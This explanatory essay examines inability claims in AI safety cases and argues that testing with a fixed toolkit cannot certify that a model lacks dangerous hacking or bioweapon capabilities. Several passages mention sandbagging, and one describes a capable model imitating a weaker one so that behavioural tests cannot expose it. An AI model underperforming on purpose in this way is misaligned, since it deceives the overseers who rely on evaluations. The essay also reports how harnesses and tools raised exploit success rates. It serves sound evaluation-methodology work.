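# Why no fixed list of specialist tools can certify that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

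## What an inability claim says and where tools come into it

A company can argue that a new AI model is safe to release because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. The formal version of this argument is an inability claim, which states that the model cannot cause a specified harm even without safeguards such as refusals, filters and monitoring. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot break into a well-defended network or help anyone design a new weapon. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which the model tries related tasks and fails.

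A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that keeps it working in a loop and gives it memory, instructions, and connections to tools. Some tools are general, such as a web browser. Specialist tools are made for one field, such as a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something close to readable code. The tools available in one test or attack are its toolkit. The developer chooses the toolkit for a test, but attackers choose their own. Evaluators call getting the best performance out of a model elicitation, which they do through prompts, tools, extra training, and computing time. Under-elicitation means they get less out of the model than a capable user could, so the test score understates the danger.

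### Safety cases and the standard inability argument

Inability claims usually appear inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. It defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if a developer deploys it in a specific setting. The estimated probability of catastrophe during the deployment window, the period over which the claim is meant to hold, must fall below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%.

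They sort the possible arguments into four families. A developer can argue that the system is unable to do the harm, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted to behave well, or (for very advanced systems) that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the simplest of these and the one they expect developers to use first. Its standard form has six parts:

1. A red team, meaning people who take the attacker's side, has identified ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
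2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the real activity, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at the tasks themselves.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or as people modify it.
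6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

A test result directly settles only the third item. The fifth is a prediction. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can train it further on new data, and the claim has to hold after that training too. The sixth compares the red team with people it does not know. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will miss some strategies, and their main example is the harness, or scaffold. Past advances in scaffolding have greatly increased what language models can do, and a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for any given task. A developer therefore has to argue either that future advances will be too small to matter or that it will notice them in time to reassess the model.

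They also point out that it is much easier to show that a system has a dangerous capability than to show that it lacks one. A developer can show that the capability is present by demonstrating it on a set of tasks, but a system that fails those tasks might have succeeded with a better prompt.

### From the objective to the test

Suppose a developer gives a new model 20 named tools, watches it fail a series of hacking exercises, and claims that the model cannot raise a novice to the level of a trained attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the structure of a full argument for such a claim. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, presented the template as a way to make explicit the reasoning that developers were already relying on.

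At the top of the template stands the objective: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Beneath it the argument divides into conventional attacks, which use techniques people already understand, and novel ones. Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. It should examine at least the "easiest" of these, the ones that demand the least skill. If the model cannot help with the simplest route to harm, the reasoning goes, it is unlikely to help with a harder one. (This assumes that models find the same things difficult as people do, which is not obvious.)

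The template's worked risk model closely fits the running example. Its novice is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Both have a budget of up to $1,000, several weeks, commercial AI models and basic AI-enabled tools, so the difference between them is skill. Uplift generally means how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. Goemans and colleagues count uplift when the model lets someone at one tier perform like someone at a higher tier.

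The template next sets proxy tasks, because evaluators can't test a model on a real power grid. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a hidden string of text inside a practice system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how people at each tier do on the same exercises with only internet search. The developer in the example can then say that a novice with the model still scores below an apprentice without it. The quality of that comparison depends on the participants, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as someone with a real motive.

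The last step is the evaluation, which can take several forms. In a human uplift study, people attempt the tasks with the model's help. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, alone or with occasional hints from an evaluator. The template calls for considering both, because an attacker with some technical skill might achieve more by building an agent around the model than by chatting with it.

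### Where the tools come in

Even if everything up to this point is in order, the score could still be too low. The template therefore includes a further claim that there was no under-elicitation, and its toolkit requirement is part of this claim. Goemans and colleagues divide the claim by cause into "prosaic" under-elicitation, where the evaluators did not work hard enough, and sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose.

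How hard evaluators must work depends on the attacker in the risk model. Under the most demanding standard, they give the model tools and a good harness, fine-tune it, and repeat the process until further effort brings little gain. Ideally they stop only when no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement. In the running example, the developer uses the 20 tools to try to meet this requirement. The tools support one branch of one side-claim near the bottom of the diagram, and the objective at the top does not mention them. Higher in the diagram, the finding that the model failed with these 20 tools becomes a claim that it cannot succeed at all.

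The developer can reply that the template does not require tests with every conceivable tool. It defines prosaic under-elicitation as effort that falls short of the "reasonably foreseeable" elicitation capabilities of the attacker in question. A test that leaves out a state agency's equipment may still be a fair test of a novice with $1,000. This limit is sensible, because without something like it no evaluation would ever end. But someone has to judge which tools a novice will be able to get, and how long that judgement will stay true. The template itself lists, among its defeaters (stated reasons why the evidence might fail to support a claim), that some people who improve a model's performance have reasons to keep quiet about it.

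The two causes also don't cover every case. Suppose a tool that nobody could reasonably have foreseen appears a month after the test, and the model succeeds with it. The test result understated what the model could do, even though the evaluators were not careless by the template's definition and the model was not holding back. The template's further claim that prosaic under-elicitation and sandbagging are together all the key sources of the problem is meant to exclude such cases. Goemans and colleagues assume this without giving evidence.

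They treat another completeness claim, the split of attacks into conventional and novel, quite differently. They offer no evidence for it either, but they need none, because the two categories are opposites and every attack must fall into one or the other. Nothing similar guarantees that a list of the causes of under-elicitation, or a list of tools, is complete. In their conclusion, they describe this sort of uncertainty, including how many evaluation setups are enough, as perhaps the core challenge for safety cases in AI.

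The developer in the example has direct evidence only for a narrower, conditional inability claim: as of this date, this model does not reach the level of a trained attacker when this type of attacker uses it with this toolkit and this budget. The dispute is about whether anything justifies inferring the unconditional claim from this one.

### Where such claims stand in late 2026

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to become less convincing as AI systems grew more capable. They rated tests for dangerous capabilities as strong evidence about weak systems but poorly suited to powerful ones, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. By late 2026, their expectation had partly come true.

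The decisions depend on capability thresholds, the levels of performance at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger protection. Developers set their own thresholds. In Europe, they can also follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and commits signatories to assessing and reducing severe risks, including those from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons.

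OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol one level down, at High. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. Because it could no longer claim inability, OpenAI tightened security at once and paused some internal work with the model, though no one had yet established that Astra had the capability.

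A little over three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that Astra meets the threshold, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for developing exploits. Because the model might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent, serious vulnerabilities, during which Astra also found and used two that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI repeated the wording about tools and access in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it released the model on 3 September, and it now bases its case for release on safeguards.

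OpenAI added the phrase about tools when explaining what the finding means; it is not in the threshold's two conditions. The phrase causes no problem for a positive finding, because one toolkit with which the model succeeds is enough. To deny the same capability on the same reading, a developer would have to rule out success with every toolkit that might turn out to be the right one.

Anthropic still relies on an inability judgement for one of its thresholds, though not on that alone. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, if it can functionally replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. In June 2026, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (one underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable), Anthropic judged that the model falls short because it is weak at open-ended invention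 and at recovering from critical errors. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams, and it released Fable 5 with new filters on advanced biology research.

The evidence was mixed. In an exercise on protecting crops from disease, six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist, which suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, though six teams is a very small sample. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, none of the five teams produced a plan that survived stress-testing without critical gaps. Participants in the biology exercises generally had an earlier version of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed, along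 with extended thinking, web search and "research tools". One of the automated tests for this threshold compared the model with protein language models, which are specialist tools for predicting how proteins behave. That comparison does not show how well the model can use such tools, which an inability claim has to cover.

In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that a later model, Mythos 5.1, also falls short of CB-2. MCNAIR published an outside review of that decision and pointed out that the decision relied on labour-intensive exercises with human participants. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the threshold dated from May.

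Mythos 5.2 followed in November, again below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also reported that teams ran into significant operational problems, which it attributed partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability. If so, the low scores may partly reflect under-elicitation, and a team with a smoother setup might have scored higher. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2, but expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses these models show, and doubts that current testing would reveal it in advance.

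## The argument against fixed lists, premise by premise

Whether a developer can get from the conditional claim to the unconditional one depends on exactly what the unconditional claim says, which a safety case can leave unclear. Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing reasons for some steps, and unresolved defeaters (reasons the argument might fail). Two reviewers took separate branches of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element, and then criticised each other's work, a process that is much easier when the claim is precise.

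For the running example, in which the attacker is a novice with a budget of $1,000, the full claim looks like this. Let T be the set of all toolkits that such a novice could use during the deployment window. For each toolkit t in T, let s(t) be the model's success rate at the harmful task when the novice gives it t. Let θ be the success rate that marks the capability threshold. The inability claim is then:

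s(t) < θ for every t in T.

The evaluators tested a list of toolkits, L, and found that s(t) < θ for every t in L. The argument that this is not enough has four premises:

1. The inability claim covers every toolkit in T, and not only those in L.
2. Tools can change the success rate enough to carry a model across the threshold.
3. Any list leaves out some of the toolkits in T.
4. Results with the listed toolkits do not limit what the model would do with the others.

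If all four premises hold, a model could fail with every toolkit on the list and the inability claim could still be false, so those failures don't establish the claim. They don't show that the model is dangerous either, because the claim could also be true. Each premise has at least one serious reply.

### Which toolkits the claim covers

The usual definitions support a broad reading. Clymer and colleagues define an inability argument as one that holds "in any realistic setting", which includes settings where the attacker has better tools than the evaluators had. But a developer can make T smaller by choosing a weaker attacker. Goemans and colleagues allow this by letting evaluators do less elicitation for less sophisticated attackers.

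Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can in principle settle whether people could misuse a current model, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting results out of it. Evaluators can work with versions of the model that have had no safety training, and they can fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think these advantages are probably enough to outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state with large resources and its own specialists. Since states keep their best methods secret, evaluators cannot be sure how good they need to be. If the model's weights leak, or the developer publishes them, attackers have nearly the same advantages as the evaluators.

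So assuming a narrower attacker is a legitimate reply, and it is most convincing for amateurs who have no access to the weights. But it doesn't shrink T to the 20 tools on the list, because a novice can download tools they couldn't build, and the claim has to hold for the whole deployment window. The reply also narrows the claim, and a developer that tests for a novice and then announces that its model "cannot" break into networks has switched to a broader one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, include this fault in a checklist for arguments about cyber misuse. Their example is a safety case that defines "uplift" more strictly near the top of the argument than in the claims underneath.

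### How much difference a tool can make

The best-known demonstration, from 2024, used CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, according to Barnett and Thiergart. If the threshold had been 50%, the first test would have supported a claim that the model lacked this capability, and the second would have refuted it.

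It's hard to say how much of such a gain comes from the tools themselves, because people who improve a harness tend to change several things at once. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, tried to separate the factors for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They started from Claude Opus 4.6's published score of 80.8% and estimated that nine successive reductions in the quality of the setup would lower it to 9.9%. The step that removed the tools cut the score to 69% of its previous value, but this figure comes from comparing models from different companies. Six of the nine steps are interpolations from the nearest public results, and the other three also involve a change of model. *Frontier Lag* presents the exercise as an illustration, and it is weak evidence about any particular tool.

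The premise requires only that some toolkit in T could make enough difference to this model. A developer could deny this by arguing that the model is too weak for any tool to help. Clymer and colleagues give OpenAI's early model GPT-2 as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine a toolkit that would change that. The reply is sound for GPT-2, but developers no longer argue about models that weak. For a model closer to the threshold, they have to say how far below it the model is and why no tool could make up the difference.

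Barnett and Thiergart also predict, though they call this very uncertain, that future systems may depend less on harnesses and specialist tools because developers may train them directly to act as agents. If so, scores will vary less between toolkits and tests will be more accurate. But scores will vary less because the model does well even with poor tools, so the added accuracy would rarely support a claim that the model lacks a capability.

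### When the tool does the whole job

Suppose someone writes a program that breaks into a network on its own once the user types in an address. Any model that can type an address will succeed almost every time with this program. Under the formal claim above, s(t) is then greater than θ, so nearly every model ever released fails the test. That can't be right, because the danger comes from the program and would be the same without the model.

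The formal claim therefore has to be about uplift. Let b(t) be the success rate of the same novice using toolkit t without the model. The model's contribution is then

u(t) = s(t) − b(t),

and the claim becomes that u(t) stays below some limit for every t in T. This fits the way Clymer and colleagues define causing a catastrophe. On their definition, a developer's AI systems cause one only if it would have been unlikely without their direct involvement.

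Suppose a novice with the automatic program succeeds 95% of the time without the model and 96% with it, so the model adds one percentage point. Now suppose the tool is a decompiler whose output only a trained analyst can read. The novice might succeed 1% of the time without the model and 60% with a model that can read the output. Neither the decompiler nor the model is much of a threat without the other, and an inability claim has to rule out this kind of toolkit. The comparison is only fair if the person working without the model has the same tools. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the human comparison groups have only internet search, so if evaluators add a decompiler on the model's side alone, some of the measured uplift will come from the decompiler.

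AI-native tools, which are designed for a model to operate, are harder to classify. If a person can get nothing out of such a tool by hand, the model receives credit for the entire result, even if the toolmaker did most of the difficult work. This seems correct, since the attack would not happen without a model. But if a dozen other models could operate the tool equally well, withdrawing any one of them would change nothing, so each developer could truthfully say that its own model adds no risk. The uplift version of the claim suits one developer's decision about one release, but it misses harm that becomes possible because many such models are available.

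The tool may also be another AI model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a model might become more capable by using models released later as tools. The relevant measure is again how much more the pair achieves than the newer model alone. If the newer model could do the whole job, the older one adds nothing.

With this correction the four premises stand, as long as "success" means success that the attacker could not have had with the tool alone.

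### From the listed tools to the missing ones

Lists are always incomplete because evaluators write them on a particular date from the tools they know about, while attackers choose their tools later and have no duty to tell anyone. The next three sections give the evidence: toolmakers release new tools after the test, attackers keep some tools to themselves, and tools can do things together that they can't do separately. A possible exception is a test in which the agent could have written any missing tool itself, since a short list might then stand in for a much longer one. A later section examines whether agents can do this.

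Barrett and colleagues tried to put probabilities on all eight defeaters in the template by Goemans and colleagues. They used a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist or futurist, and let them revise their estimates over as many as five rounds. On what evaluators might miss, the panel gave a 62% chance that developers' limited view of how others enhance models is a real problem for the argument, and a 73% chance that attackers having datasets the evaluators lack is one. Ten repeat runs produced similar figures, but agreement among copies of one small model is weak evidence of accuracy. The estimates also leave out any work a developer might do to fix the problems. They show that the doubts are plausible, but the numbers themselves deserve little weight.

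Even an incomplete list would be enough if results on it limited what could happen with tools outside it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why they do not do this by themselves. Suppose evaluators draw prompts from one distribution, Q, but people will use the model on prompts from another, P. A clean result on Q limits the rate of harm on Q but sets no upper limit on P, because all the harm could sit in a region that Q almost never reaches and P almost always does. To say anything about P, the developer needs a further assumption that links the two. The same reasoning applies to toolkits, because the evaluators sampled only L and the attackers' choices may fall almost entirely outside it.

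Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a mathematical study of what evaluators can certify, points out that an AI system can be defined in two ways. If the system is the bare model, a tool's output is just another input to it. If the system is the model together with its harness and tools, changing the tools gives a different system. Either way, a developer that tested the model with 20 tools has not tested it with a twenty-first, which either supplies inputs that the bare model did not receive in the test or makes a system that nobody has examined. Mahran's theorems concern which differences between inputs a system can detect, and they carry the same restriction that a pass on a limited set of cases certifies the system only on that set.

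Developers usually use a safety margin as the linking assumption. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers critics of capability testing by recommending that policymakers treat test results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins. The developer then needs a number m such that no toolkit in T raises the result by more than m above the best result on the list. If that best result plus m is still below the limit, the inability claim follows and the argument against it fails. But someone still has to justify m, and the results on the list don't do that. Barnett and Thiergart say that there are no principled methods for telling whether a test has drawn out the best a model can do. A later section covers attempts to set a margin anyway.

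### How a missing tool affects confidence

Developers could reply that they never aimed for certainty and need only be confident enough. Barrett and colleagues examined what that confidence would require by applying Assurance 2.0, an existing method for assessing safety cases, to the cyber template. The method distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim.

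A missing toolkit is an undercutting defeater, meaning that the test results may be accurate and still not support the conclusion. A developer therefore can't remove the doubt by running the same tests more carefully. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the safety case. The developer must refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or openly accept what remains as a residual risk. Barrett and colleagues also suggest adding a category to the method called "contextual doubt" for outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer does not control. The future supply of tools fits this description well.

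They also did the arithmetic for a small part of a safety case, the argument that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This argument has seven components, and all of them must hold. If the doubts about them are independent, overall confidence is the product of the seven confidences, so reaching 95% requires about 99.3% in each. With less demanding illustrative values, such as 60% for detecting every new attack within a day, overall confidence was about 20%.

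That example is about monitoring, but a claim about toolkits has the same structure, because the model has to fail with every one of them. A developer that was 99% sure about each of 20 toolkits would be only about 82% sure about all of them if the doubts were independent. In practice the true figure would be higher, because a model that fails with one decompiler will probably fail with a similar one. The omitted toolkits are a bigger problem, because the developer has no test results for estimating how confident to be about them.

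### Whether this condemns all finite testing

If this argument works, it may seem to prove too much, because every test is finite and an argument that rejected all tests would be useless. Engineers certify bridges as safe without testing them under every possible load, and regulators certify drugs as safe before every patient has tried them.

Kaur calculates which claims finite tests can certify. Suppose a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts. The chance that it gets through 299 independent prompts without doing so is below 5%, so a clean result on a test of that size is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Meeting the same standard for a rate of 0.01% takes 29,956 prompts. Kaur also finds that when evaluators use 520 prompts to test whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output.

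These calculations assume that the test and the real world draw from the same pool, but attackers do not draw at random. Suppose a novice could assemble 1,000 different toolkits and exactly one lets the model succeed. An evaluator who samples 50 at random has a 95% chance of missing it. This would matter little if users also picked at random, because only one in 1,000 would find it. But attackers look for what works and can tell one another when they find it, and all of them may then use the toolkit the evaluator missed.

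Engineers also know from physics how steel behaves between the loads they test, so they can infer that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. No adversary directs wind and traffic at the weakest joint. Evaluators have no comparable law from which to infer that a model that fails with one decompiler will also fail with a better one. Cars and aircraft software also have established standards for how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has none.

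Builders who do face an adversary tend to claim less. A burglary rating for a safe gives the number of minutes the safe resisted a specified set of tools, and nobody takes it to mean that no tool could open the safe. According to the argument against fixed lists, AI developers should report their test results in the same way. They can still test a model with a fixed list of tools, but they shouldn't infer from the results that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

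A test can support a claim by making it more likely to be true, but certifying the claim takes enough evidence for the stakes involved. In Kaur's example, a skilled team runs a campaign to draw a harmful capability out of a model. Such campaigns succeed 90% of the time against models that have the capability and 10% of the time against models whose risk is acceptable. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the team tries. To know the 90% figure, the team has to run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

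The strength of this support depends on which tools would reveal the hidden capability. If tools like the listed ones would reveal it, a good campaign will probably find it, so a failure is strong evidence that the model lacks it. If only a tool that nobody on the team has would reveal it, the campaign will fail about equally often whether or not the model is dangerous, so a failure is almost no evidence. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that its model lacks the first kind of capability while knowing little about the second.

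### What a fixed list can establish

A list is most reliable when used to prove that a capability exists. Barnett and Thiergart treat success on a task as conclusive evidence that the model can do at least that much, though they say it's unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. Tools missing from the list don't weaken this evidence, as was also true of OpenAI's finding about Astra.

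A list is also useful for comparing models. If two models attempt the same tasks with the same tools, the toolkit cannot explain a difference between their results. But that difference may not persist with other tools, and small differences take a lot of testing to detect. Kaur calculates that detecting the difference between a 1% harm rate and a 0.5% rate 80% of the time takes about 3,679 prompts per model, while 299 are enough to put a limit on a single model's rate.

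Regulators can use a list as a minimum standard for testers. If attackers commonly use a certain decompiler, an evaluation without it is inadequate, and a published list makes the omission easy to spot. Testers should still be expected to look for better tools than those listed. Reporting how the same setup performs on a model known to have the capability would also check the testers' skill, which a list of tools cannot do.

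Finally, a list can support a conditional inability claim, such as the one about the novice and the 20 tools. Barrett and colleagues observe that a developer may be able to make a weaker claim more confidently than a stronger one. Readers can also see from the conditional claim what would make it out of date, such as a new tool or a bigger budget.

A conditional claim still depends on the model making an honest effort. Mahran proves that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can draw can also ignore some of them and answer just as a weaker model would. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one in this way, because it cannot respond to a difference it does not detect. If the imitation is exact, no test of behaviour can expose it. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they can show that it lacks one only if we assume it is cooperating. This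 applies to the tools on the list as well as to the others, so a conditional claim should state the assumption along with the toolkit.

Test conditions help only if they are reported with the result, and academic papers usually leave them out. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used an AI model to extract the details and checked samples of its work against human coders. Among the papers whose full text they could analyse, only 5.6% of those testing a model capable of using tools reported whether it had access to any, and 18.4% gave the date of the test. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.18%, disclosed every setting that applied. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability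 claim without its elicitation setup is a claim about a test configuration.

Their audit doesn't cover developers' own safety tests, and they did not rerun any experiments to see whether better tools would have changed the results. A paper that doesn't mention tools may also have used them. But readers of such a paper can't tell which conditional claim its results support, or when a new tool has made that claim out of date.

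## Tools designed for AI models after the list is written

Some of the tools that appear after evaluators have written their list are AI-native, meaning they are designed for a model to operate. Most older specialist tools were designed for a person at a screen. In FreeCAD, a desktop program engineers use to draw parts, a person can look at the drawing to see whether a change worked, but a model working from screenshots has to infer this from the image. *CLI-Anything* (2026) gives such programs text commands that let a model request the project's current state, list past changes, undo a mistake or try out a plan without altering anything.

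A person could type these commands too, so the definition depends on whom the tool was designed for, not who can use it. An AI-native tool may also be an old tool with a new layer, such as a decompiler that rearranges its output for a model. The old tool's name may already be on the evaluators' list.

### How an interface made for a model helps it

The simplest improvement is readable output. Programs that build or analyse software can print thousands of lines, which a person skims for the error. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) gave agents 35 tasks that each involved installing an analysis tool and running it on a real project. The best harness cut every log down to its beginning, its end and any line that matched one of 70 known signs of failure. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded at 89% of the tasks with this harness, but only 51% with the raw logs, because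 the important messages were lost among hundreds of unrelated lines even when the model could take in the whole log. The gap is 13 of the 35 tasks, though its exact size is uncertain because each version ran only once.

Persistent sessions help with work that exists only inside a running program. A debugger, which pauses a program so that the user can inspect it, loses its state when it closes. People leave the window open, but many harnesses start a new session for each command. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) reports that an agent limited to one separate call per step failed every such task in all four trials. It passed every task in which it could store its progress outside the program, for instance in a file. The persistent terminal's advantage was that it made the work possible, since it was slower per step, at about 53 milliseconds against 4.

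A good interface can also reduce the number of steps a task takes. If every step succeeds 98% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, an agent completes a 50-step task 36% of the time and a 20-step task 67% of the time. Real agents often notice and fix their mistakes, so the benefit may be smaller. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that wrote short Python programs took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) than agents that typed single commands, yet fixed about as many software bugs. At the same price per token, an attacker could make more than twice as many attempts on the same budget.

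Models also often stop too early and report success, which automatic checking can catch. In the software-analysis tasks, a general coding agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have completed every task, but manual checks confirmed only 57%. The best harness had a separate step that inspected the output files and sent the agent back to work if they were inadequate. Without this step, the harness's success rate fell from 89% to 69%. Reliable checks also make repeated attempts more useful, since an attacker can run the model 20 times and keep whatever works without reading the failures.

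### Why lists based on human practice miss them

Evaluators listing hacking tools will naturally start with those human experts use, but a tool that experts depend on may do little for a model. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 100 known flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Security researchers commonly regard a debugger as critical for such work. When the team took it away, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's success rate fell from 56% to 55%, and GPT-5.1 Codex's did not change. The agents had mostly used the debugger to confirm what they already believed.

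Pu and colleagues also removed specialised command-line programs that the agents had used heavily. One model's success rate fell from 56% to 46% and the other's rose from 47% to 50%. Neither change was statistically significant, but an experiment with 100 cases could easily miss a real effect of several percentage points.

A list based on human practice also leaves out tools that have no human users, and it can't include tools that don't exist yet. Meta published CyberSecEval 2, the hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo did poorly, in the first half of 2024. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, later that year. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub each released an agent that works from the command line, and *CLI-Anything* followed in June 2026. Evaluators who tested GPT-4 Turbo when CyberSecEval 2 came out could not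 have listed any of these later releases.

Building a new toolkit doesn't take long. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a contestant who spent 17 hours preparing an agent for a hacking competition and solved 19 of its 20 challenges. The contestant adapted EnIGMA, an existing agent harness, alongside Anthropic's Claude Code, and steered the model towards tools that were "easier for the LLM to use". If a developer's claim has to hold for several months of deployment, an attacker has time to do this kind of work many times.

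### What Naptime showed in 2024

People usually cite the Naptime harness for two large gains by GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2. The model's success rate rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on "advanced memory corruption", where the task is to crash a program by making it misuse memory. Glazunov and Brand (2024) published the results for Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws. Their breakdown by model and number of attempts shows that better tools account for only part of the improvement.

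Naptime gave the model a code browser, a place to run Python, a debugger, and a tool for submitting answers to be checked automatically. Glazunov and Brand modeled the environment on a human researcher's workflow and noted that people could use it too, so Naptime is only partly specific to AI models. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's success rates.

| Test | Without Naptime, 1 attempt | Without Naptime, 20 attempts | With Naptime, 1 attempt | With Naptime, 20 attempts |
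|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| Advanced memory corruption, without an unintended easy solution | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, one attempt with Naptime was much more successful than 20 attempts without it, so repeated attempts cannot explain the gain. But besides adding tools, Naptime let the model write out its reasoning and take up to 16 steps, whereas Meta's original prompt allowed only a bare answer. Glazunov and Brand did not test reasoning without the tools, so it is unknown how much of the 71% each contributed.

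The memory corruption result is weaker than the usual figures suggest. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper, not the 24% given as the starting point. Glazunov and Brand then added a program that detects memory errors more reliably, which doubled the score to 32% before the model had any new tools. Naptime added only 4 points on a single attempt, but 34 over 20 attempts. Some of the test programs had an accidental flaw that made them easy to crash, and with that flaw removed, the gains were 6 points on a single attempt and 23 over 20. Without Naptime, extra attempts soon stopped helping, so its main effect on this test was to make repeated attempts more useful.

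The results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 21% of the buffer overflow tests with Naptime and 20 attempts, compared with 19% without Naptime. Glazunov and Brand saw smaller models struggle to chain several tools together. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 26%, but 72% when they added a sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. Evaluators who tried these tools on GPT-3.5 Turbo with only the buffer overflow tests would have found them almost useless and might have left them off the list for GPT-4 Turbo.

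### Experiments that change only the tools

Later studies isolate the effect of the tools better. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) replaced an agent's interactive tools with a basic command line, and the agent's success rate on practice hacking exercises fell from 73% to 61%. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that, for most models, adding tools they could call directly raised accuracy on everyday computer tasks and reduced the number of steps, by varying amounts.

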